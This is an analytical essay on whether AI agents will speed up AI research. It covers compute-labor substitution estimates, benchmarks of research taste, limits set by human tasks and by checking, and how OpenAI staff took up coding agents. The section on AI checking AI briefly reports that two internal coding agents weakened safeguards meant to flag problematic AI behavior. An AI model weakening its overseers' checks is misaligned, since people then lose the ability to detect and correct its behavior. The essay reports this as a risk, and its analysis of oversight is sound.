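Larger samples reduce the first bias. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations that took 15 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, and another of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years. Individual cases ranged from 4 years for corn in the fastest areas to 54 years for steam locomotives. These figures leave out the time before the first 10%. They also include time that some users spent waiting for the technology to become cheaper for them, so they don't measure the delay after cost parity.

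The best-known cross-country estimates come from a 2010 paper by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner. This lag runs from the invention to when a country starts using the technology, so it is weak evidence about what happens after parity. Much of it is the time poor countries took to start using technologies that rich ones already had.

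New technologies also seem to raise productivity sooner than they used to. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity growth only after 1830, decades into the Industrial Revolution. The gains from information technology came unusually fast. Kishtainy expects the gains from AI to come faster than those from steam or electricity, but still to depend on new ways of organizing work.

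Generative AI has spread among the public faster than personal computers or the internet did. A regular survey of American adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of people aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that about 20% used personal computers three years after IBM launched its first PC, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

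Part of the difference is that a PC cost a household a good deal of money in 1984, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free. Users also didn't have to reorganize anything, which makes a chatbot even easier to adopt than hybrid corn. The survey counts people as users whether they ask for a recipe once a week or have handed over half their job.

Companies adopted generative AI quickly, but more than 80% of the firms using it in a McKinsey survey saw no tangible effect on their earnings (cited in Baily, Byrne and colleagues, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, 2025). Many of those firms had been using it for two years at most, while computers took five to seven years to show their full return.

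## Experiment compute as a limit on cheap AI labor

A laboratory could hand its research to agents immediately and still speed up very little if the agents spend most of their time waiting for experiment compute. The speedup depends on how well cheap labor can substitute for scarce chips.

### Why thinking does not replace testing

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model will help. Training adjusts billions of numbers through many small corrections, and nobody can work out on paper where a new method will leave them. For example, comparing two training runs would settle whether a model should see easy sums before hard ones faster than having a thousand extra researchers debate it for weeks.

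Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could predict, by reasoning alone, the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts. The models could read the task, a description of the experiment, and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn expressed the errors relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Guessing that the score would not change gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21, because retraining the same model with different random choices gives a slightly different score.

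Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and if the present trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030. So agents can already skip some experiments by predicting the results. But these tasks were small and had a record of earlier scores to learn from. Predicting how a new method will behave in a much larger model is probably harder.

Agents also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer for experiments.

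### What ten times the labor is worth

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays constant:

> research output = (a × compute^r + (1 − a) × labor^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here compute means experiment compute, and labor means the combined work of people and agents. Both are measured relative to today's level, so each starts at 1. The weight on compute, a, is between 0 and 1. At σ = 1, the formula becomes compute^a × labor^(1 − a).

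Suppose labor and compute have equal weights, and labor rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or 1.8 times today's. At σ = 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times today's.

| σ | Ten times the labor | A hundred times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
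| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, adding labor alone can raise research output only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labor gets most of the way to that ceiling, so a laboratory with a million times its present workforce would produce little more than one with ten times. The estimate that one developer's chips could sustain millions of AI researchers therefore matters a great deal if σ is 1 or more, but very little if σ is well below 1.

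The formula assumes that agents can do everything people do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many tasks, some of which only people can do, but leaves out experiment compute. The formula's output also doesn't translate directly into progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and new ideas usually get harder to find.

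### How laboratories divide their research money

A laboratory's spending gives a better estimate of the weights than assuming they are equal. If an extra dollar spent on salaries bought more research than an extra dollar spent on chips, a laboratory that minimized its costs would move money to salaries until both bought the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that in such a laboratory, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If salaries are a third of the cost, 1% more labor adds about a third of a percent to research.

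The estimate that salaries were around a third of the cost of training models dates from 2024, and nobody has published a good replacement. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the money and chips that go into AI, put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but could not separate out spending on staff.

The share has probably fallen since. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because that spending includes chips that serve customers, and pay per person may also have risen.

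Suppose a research program spends $100 million on salaries and $200 million on compute for experiments. If AI agents did all the work for free, the same experiments would still cost $200 million, so the program would save a third of its budget. That saving would pay for 50% more experiments. To save more, the laboratory would have to use the free labor to get the same results from fewer experiments.

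Most of the remaining cost goes to finding out what works. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million (10%) went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models it never released.

The 10% figure is based on other estimates. Epoch AI took the total from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It assumed that the final training run of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, under a quarter of the total. The conclusion that the run was a small share of the total is therefore more certain than the 10% figure.

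Copying others does not remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they trail the leading laboratories and can learn from what those laboratories publish.

### What four companies' choices reveal about σ

Budget shares give the effect of a small change in labor, but the effect of a very large change depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies should have responded by using many more chips per researcher if the two are good substitutes, and should have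 barely changed the ratio if they are complements.

Measured this way, σ was 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages, a company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee. Chips and people would be strong substitutes, and cheap labor could greatly speed up research on a fixed number of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the second input to near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute used to train leading models. Leading models keep growing, so a test at the scale of the best current model needs more compute every year. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

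Both versions start from the fact that the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while the leading models grow a hundredfold. A given amount of computing then costs a tenth as much, but a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. If the input is computing, the companies bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share of spending rose, which suggests that it substitutes well for labor. If the input is full-scale experiments, the companies kept buying them as they got more expensive, which suggests that labor cannot easily replace them. The spending data cannot settle which reading is right, because they do not show which input research uses.

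The data are also poor because the four companies did not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error would not affect the results, since constant factors drop out of the calculation. A ratio that changed over time could distort both results, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. In that version, the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices.

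Whitfill and Wu also took staff numbers from a database that does not separate researchers from sales or office staff, and filled many gaps in the wage data from job postings and salary websites. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. The second estimate stayed close to zero in most of their checks, but those checks kept the assumption about research compute.

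Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such trials would also get closer to testing whether compute limits progress when labor is nearly free, because none of the four companies had access to such labor between 2014 and 2024.

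### Small experiments in place of large ones

The case for a low σ depends on researchers needing to test ideas near full scale. If an experiment a thousandth of the size predicts the full-scale result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind makes every laboratory more productive by the same factor, without changing their estimate of σ or the conditions for runaway progress. Cheap labor would overcome the limit only if it kept making small experiments better predictors of large ones.

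Some small-scale results do carry over to larger models, such as the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods for doing so. But they warn that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works as models keep growing, and consider the evidence mixed.

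Cunningham and colleagues cite one finding that suggests experiment compute could limit what cheap AI labor achieves. Improvements in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. A laboratory that tested only on small models would have missed much of this progress.

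Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which nobody has tested. Companies may have found improvements that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year and looked for methods that would use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would have more reason to look for improvements at the scale they already had.

### Choosing experiments better

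A researcher who knows which experiments to run needs fewer of them. In the formula, this skill multiplies compute, so it raises output even when σ is near zero. With equal weights and σ near zero, ten times the labor adds almost nothing by itself, but research output roughly doubles if each experiment also yields twice as much. This may be the best reply to the idea that a lack of chips will hold back cheap agents.

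Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure this skill, and they call Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in chip time its compute multiplier. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gave almost the same multiplier, 2.25. The supply of AI computing power has lately grown about 2.6-fold a year, so a multiplier of 2.3 that held across a laboratory's research would equal about ten months of that growth.

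The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). Doubling every three months means a 16-fold gain in a year, far more than any plausible growth in chips. If this rate of improvement carried over to the experiments that laboratories run, compute would soon stop being much of a limit.

There are good reasons to doubt that this speedup will carry over fully. The models have become much faster at reaching scores that experts can reach, but the quality of their final results, regardless of speed, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks also had a clear score, and an earlier model lost about half its advantage without one.

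The multiplier also measures time on a single chip that runs one experiment after another. A score of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. This is not equivalent to getting the same result with half the hardware, because a laboratory with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once and learns less between rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn expect the multiplier for parallel work to grow faster than the one they measured, but they did not test this.

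The models also checked their results less carefully than the strongest experts, who first measured how much a score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. On one chip, a false improvement wastes a few hours, but a laboratory that builds it into a large training run could lose months.

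Extra thinking can save some compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It wrote down predictions, listed the results that would make it abandon an experiment, and read more of the literature. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with compute, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

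By a rough calculation from the reported cost figures, the extra thinking cost about $140 per run and saved 11 of the 40 hours of chip time, worth $28, so it would not pay on one chip. If each experiment ran on a hundred chips and the thinking saved the same number of hours, it would save about $2,750 for the same $140. Agents are therefore most likely to replace compute with thinking in the largest experiments, provided that they can judge these as well as small ones.

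### How fast the supply of chips grows

The supply of chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

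If compute and labor grow at the same rate, so does research output in the formula. The value of cheap labor can therefore be expressed as the time chips would need to produce the same gain. The table assumes a labor weight of one third, based on the 2024 salary estimate, and 2.6-fold yearly growth.

| σ | Gain from ten times the labor | Equivalent chip growth | Gain from a hundred times the labor | Equivalent chip growth |
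|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 months | 1.5 | 5 months |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 months | 4.6 | 19 months |
| 2 | 3.0 | 14 months | 16 | 35 months |

Each gain happens only once, so research can keep growing faster than the supply of chips only if labor does too and σ is not much below 1. Labor may be growing that fast. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips and software are especially good at running them. If σ is 1 and all research labor grew 4.6-fold a year while experiment compute grew 2.6-fold, research output would grow about 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold.

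A leading laboratory can expand its computing power faster than the world does for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. If it held a tenth of the world's capacity and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would hold all of it in a little over five years. Long before then, it could keep up that pace only if the whole industry built faster. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, because investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Money is not the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic's expansion as a test case. But chips have been scarce, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

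More chips may not bring more experiments at the scale of a laboratory's leading model. If the laboratory triples both its research compute and the size of that model, it can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. To run more, it must grow its models more slowly than its supply of chips, which a company in a race may be unwilling to do.

Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated whether research could keep accelerating without more people or chips, as agents built models that were better at choosing experiments. They assumed that the TasteVal trend would hold for the research that laboratories do, which they call a naive extrapolation. With AI directing every experiment and no money going to human researchers, the acceleration continued for most plausible values of how much research improves with better models. If a third of research spending still went to people, it continued only for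 the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI probably spent a larger share than that on experiments in 2024.

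## Research tasks that remain human and the work of checking

Adding chips doesn't speed up an experiment that is waiting for a person. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on one experiment, with 20 hours writing and fixing code, eight watching the training run, eight analyzing the result and four deciding what to try next. Even if agents did the coding and monitoring instantly and for free, 12 hours of work would remain, so she could finish at most 3.3 experiments a week. If agents also did the analysis, she could finish ten a week and would spend all her time deciding what to try next.

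In real research, doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. A team without time to think carefully about five ideas can have agents build and test all five. How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which is a different σ from the one between chips and labor.

### A ceiling on partly automated research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, turns this into a formula. Tadepalli distinguishes two ways in which AI gets better at research. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do, counting each task by the time it takes people. Efficiency is the amount of research work that AI does per unit of inference compute. Since every task is necessary to some degree, σ is below 1, and even unlimited AI labor can raise research output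 only up to a ceiling:

> highest possible output = output with people alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and σ is near 0. People all move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labor and research output doubles. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the abundant AI work also makes up for some of the work that people have no time for. The exponent is then 1 ÷ 0.39, or 2.56, and output can reach at most 2^2.56, or 5.9, times what people produce alone.

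| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Half | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 35 | 3,500 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 370 | 760,000 |

Tadepalli set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and treated anything from 0 to 0.83 as plausible. Within that range, a laboratory that left only a tenth of its research to people could speed up by as little as tenfold or almost without limit. The formula therefore can't predict how much partial automation would speed up research until someone measures σ between the tasks of AI research.

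It does show that falling token prices eventually stop mattering. If σ is near 0, a laboratory that has reached cost parity on half of its work can at most double its research, however cheap its agents become. To go further, it has to hand over more kinds of work to agents.

The tasks that people still do also become more valuable as the others get cheaper. If σ is near 0 and agents do nine tenths of the work for almost nothing, output depends only on how much work gets done on the last tenth. An agent that doubled that work would double the laboratory's output, so the laboratory would pay far more for it than it pays the people the agent assisted. Laboratories may therefore automate their last tasks before they reach cost parity.

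A version of this argument about the whole economy is much more pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". In their model of the American economy, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. The gains are this small because people still do some tasks even when machines do most of them, and people improve slowly.

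Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model to the past pace of automation, when machines took decades to take over a large share of tasks. AI research is a single, almost entirely digital activity, and agents have taken over some of it within months. Weak links could hold it back in the same way, but the model's results for 2040 and 2060 are a poor guide to the timing.

### Whether people or AI labor would run short first

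No laboratory has unlimited AI labor, so the table applies Tadepalli's formula to a limited amount. It uses σ = 0.61 and shows output relative to what people would produce alone.

| AI labor relative to human staff | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

When AI can do only half of the research tasks, a modest number of agents gets most of the possible gain, and human labor limits further progress. When AI can do nine tenths of them, the laboratory needs vast numbers of agents to get close to the maximum gain, so the supply of AI labor becomes the limit. Learning to do more tasks adds no agents, so the same chips have to cover more work.

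Tadepalli used this to ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so each doubling of cumulative research effort has to at least double both the supply of AI labor and the ceiling set by human tasks. From past data, Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of effort multiplies the supply of AI labor by about 2.1 and the ceiling by about 11. The ceiling would then rise much faster than necessary, while the supply of AI labor would grow barely fast enough.

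Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs over plausible ranges, efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%, and progress kept accelerating in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The biggest unknown is how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. One estimate, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is less than 1.1-fold a year.

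Cunningham and colleagues used another method and reached a slightly more pessimistic answer. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by around 9%, but that figure is rising.

The conclusion that human tasks are the looser limit depends on how Tadepalli measured capability. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and set that length to METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then used the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do.

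Test tasks are probably a poor guide to long research projects. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less. If laboratories have relatively more long projects than METR's tests do, each doubling of the time horizon automates less. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates about 30%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capability is getting harder to measure.

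Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic's index weights tasks by the time they take people, as Tadepalli's α does, so the two can be roughly compared. The share that people led fell by about a quarter in those six months, whereas at Tadepalli's baseline rate it would have fallen by about 72%.

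If Anthropic's slower rate is right, doubling research effort raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.7, and human tasks become a tighter limit than efficiency. The comparison is crude, because Claude still worked under human supervision and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Six months is also a short period, and the share has been rising quickly. But the comparison shows that Tadepalli's main finding could reverse with a different measure of capability.

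### Has research hit a ceiling yet?

Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, at least on clearly defined tasks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) identifies AI assistance as the likely cause of most of the gain. If human tasks were already a hard limit, AI could not have sped up research this much. With AI doing 26% of the work, the ceiling is about 1.35 times the output of people alone if σ is near 0, and about 2.2 times at σ = 0.61.

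This suggests that σ is not close to 0, because otherwise a 26% share could not explain so large a gain. Alternatively, agents may also speed up the 74% of the work that people lead. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, so METR could not separate AI's contribution from other causes with certainty.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a stronger conclusion from the assessment. He summarizes it as finding no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating, and thinks AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. This is the best evidence against the idea that human tasks will soon hold research back.

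Outsiders can't examine most of that evidence, however, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. A bottleneck also shows up only once the other tasks are fast, so a laboratory can double its pace without reaching the task that will eventually limit it.

### How unevenly agents perform at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on which research tasks agents finish by themselves, estimating how long each delegated task would have taken a person. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

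Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These figures do not fit well with Tadepalli's assumption that a model can do every task up to a certain length and no longer ones. A laboratory whose agents did most short tasks very well could still have to wait for people to do one kind of short task.

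OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks where it could not tell whether the agent had succeeded. If those tasks are the ones that are hard to check, the success rates are higher than they would be for all delegated work.

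OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. Share of output is a poor measure of importance, because choosing the next experiment may take a paragraph while building it may take thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI said people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. "Humans are still central to AI development," the company said in November, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

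People's edge in research ideas could shrink soon. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticized AI agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

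The success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI cautions. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 40%. If they learn to keep most of the difficult tasks, so that three quarters of the delegated tasks are routine, the rate rises to 50% even though the agents are no better. If they trust the agents more and delegate harder tasks, the rate can fall while the agents improve. Either way, the rate does not measure the share of all research that agents could do, because it leaves out the tasks that nobody thought worth delegating.

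### What it takes to know that a result is right

Checking is one of the tasks that remain human, and the work grows with the number of results. If a person needs two hours to check each result, ten people working eight-hour days can check 40 results a day, whether agents produce 50 or 50,000. Unchecked results can't substitute for checked ones, so the column for σ near 0 applies. If checking took a tenth of the human work on each result and could not be made faster, research could speed up at most tenfold.

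Some kinds of results take much more work to check than others. A computer can verify a formal proof, and anyone can rerun a program that is supposed to be faster. It takes longer to judge whether new code will be easy to maintain, or whether an analysis supports its conclusion. Checking whether a new training method still works in a leading model is the most expensive, because it may take a full-scale training run.

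Agents tend to be best at work that is easy to check, because companies can train them on it by trial and error with an automatic score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it has in mathematics and programming. If so, the last tasks that agents take over will also be the ones that take the most work to check.

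Testing many more ideas can make each promising result less reliable. Suppose a team picks its 20 best ideas, five of which work, and tries each in a small test. The test passes 90% of the ideas that work and, by luck, 5% of those that don't. About five ideas pass, and nearly all of them are good. Now suppose agents let the team test 1,000 ideas, of which only 20 work because the team was already testing its best ones. The test passes 18 good ideas and 49 bad ones. The team has four times as many good ideas, but it has to confirm 67 at full scale instead of five.

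Repeating the small test would eliminate most of the 49 with little computing time, because few ideas pass twice by chance. But repetition does not help with an idea that really works in a small model and fails in a large one. Testing several ideas in the same large run saves computing time, but if the run goes badly, someone has to find out which idea caused the problem.

Mathematics offers an example of the burden of checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made more corrections later in the month.

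Ordinary software needs checking beyond its tests too. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. It started from the code as it stood before a person did each task, in an environment METR had set up. Its work passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR found none of the passing work ready to use. Fixing that work would have taken a person about 26 minutes on average, roughly a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand. The agent had often neglected documentation, writing its own tests, or general code quality.

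### When AI made developers slower

METR's best-known study of this problem is dated, but it is a clear case of AI producing work quickly and people then losing the time it saved. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the study, they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%.

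The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI and could see more of its mistakes. AI researchers in a laboratory are in a similar position. If a forecaster had asked the developers in 2025 whether AI had reached cost parity, they would have given the wrong answer, because people notice the typing they avoid more easily than the time they spend reading and correcting.

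METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these estimates understated the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR also struggled to measure time for developers who ran several agents at once.

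AI probably went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up within a year. METR's difficulty also shows that the cost of human work can't be measured fairly once people refuse to work without AI. Both trials are far out of date for today's agents, which work unattended for hours on tasks that a person would once have done with them.

### Can AI check AI?

Someone who expects rapid automation can reasonably reply that checking is another research task, so agents will soon do it too. Finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, and a laboratory can have many agents review each result for less than it pays a researcher for an hour. In OpenAI's figures, agents do best at watching training runs, which is a kind of checking. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing and repairing a broken pipeline, then testing the repair before asking an engineer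 whether to deploy it.

People could also check a sample instead of everything. If 4% of an agent's accepted results were wrong, a careful check of 100 chosen at random would find at least one error about 98% of the time. The number of checks needed to notice such a problem is about the same whether the agent produced a thousand results or a million. People may therefore soon check only a tiny fraction of the work.

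Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much additional AI reviewers can help. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 20 are wrong, and a single AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors, missing six. If each reviewer's misses are independent, three reviewers together miss only about half an error on average (20 × 0.3³). But if four of the six missed errors come from a misunderstanding that every copy shares, three reviewers together miss just over four, and a thousand reviewers still miss four.

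Testing one reviewer would give the same score whether or not reviewers share mistakes, so a laboratory could easily believe that its checks were eight times better than they were. Using reviewers based on different models would help, though they may still share mistakes because companies train their models on much of the same text. Checks by people or experiments catch shared errors because they do not rely on the model's judgment.

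The harm from an unnoticed error also depends on how the laboratory uses the result. An error in a throwaway analysis does little harm. But if agents wrongly conclude that a new training method is safe to scale, the laboratory may use it to build its next model, which will then review later work. Checking a sample of the agents' work does not prevent this, because it estimates their error rate without finding every error. Sampling also works only if people can recognize mistakes, and they may not be able to tell whether a training method is flawed without an expensive training run.

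Agents may also interfere with the checks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. A lab that uses agents to review agents therefore needs some checks that its agents cannot change and people who notice when those checks stop working.

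## How AI laboratories have adopted agents, and how they differ from factories

The laboratories gave agents much of their daily work before solving these problems of checking. OpenAI has published the most detail about the change, with enough dates to compare it with the changes in factories, farms and telephone exchanges in the last century.

### How agents spread inside OpenAI

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, but its own staff mostly kept using ChatGPT for several months. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex through August 2025. The average engineer had shifted most of their use to Codex by December, and legal, finance and recruiting staff did the same around April 2026. By June 2026, the median employee in the research department was generating 56 times as many tokens with the company's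 AI tools as in November 2025.

Engineers therefore took about eight months from the product's release to reach majority use, and lawyers about a year. Iowa's corn farmers, the quickest adopters among the historical cases, took about five years to plant half their corn land with hybrids after good seed became the better buy. The periods for agents and corn start at different points, and measuring use by share of tokens exaggerates the change, because an agent working through a long task writes far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Still, no reasonable adjustment for these differences would make the engineers' adoption as slow as the farmers'.

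The table shows what the researchers' daily use of agents would have cost in 2026 at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| 2026 | Median researcher | Researcher at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The March figure comes from a blog post by the investor Tunguz, and the September figures follow from the growth rates that EconoTimes reported for October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on trend lines fitted to the company's data. The dollar figures probably grew faster than the amount of work. OpenAI attributes part of the October increase to researchers choosing more expensive models, and part to changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

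Running time measures how much agents are used, without accounting for prices. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays of eight hours for every human workday. In October the average was 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI, which is roughly two agents running day and night for each person. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

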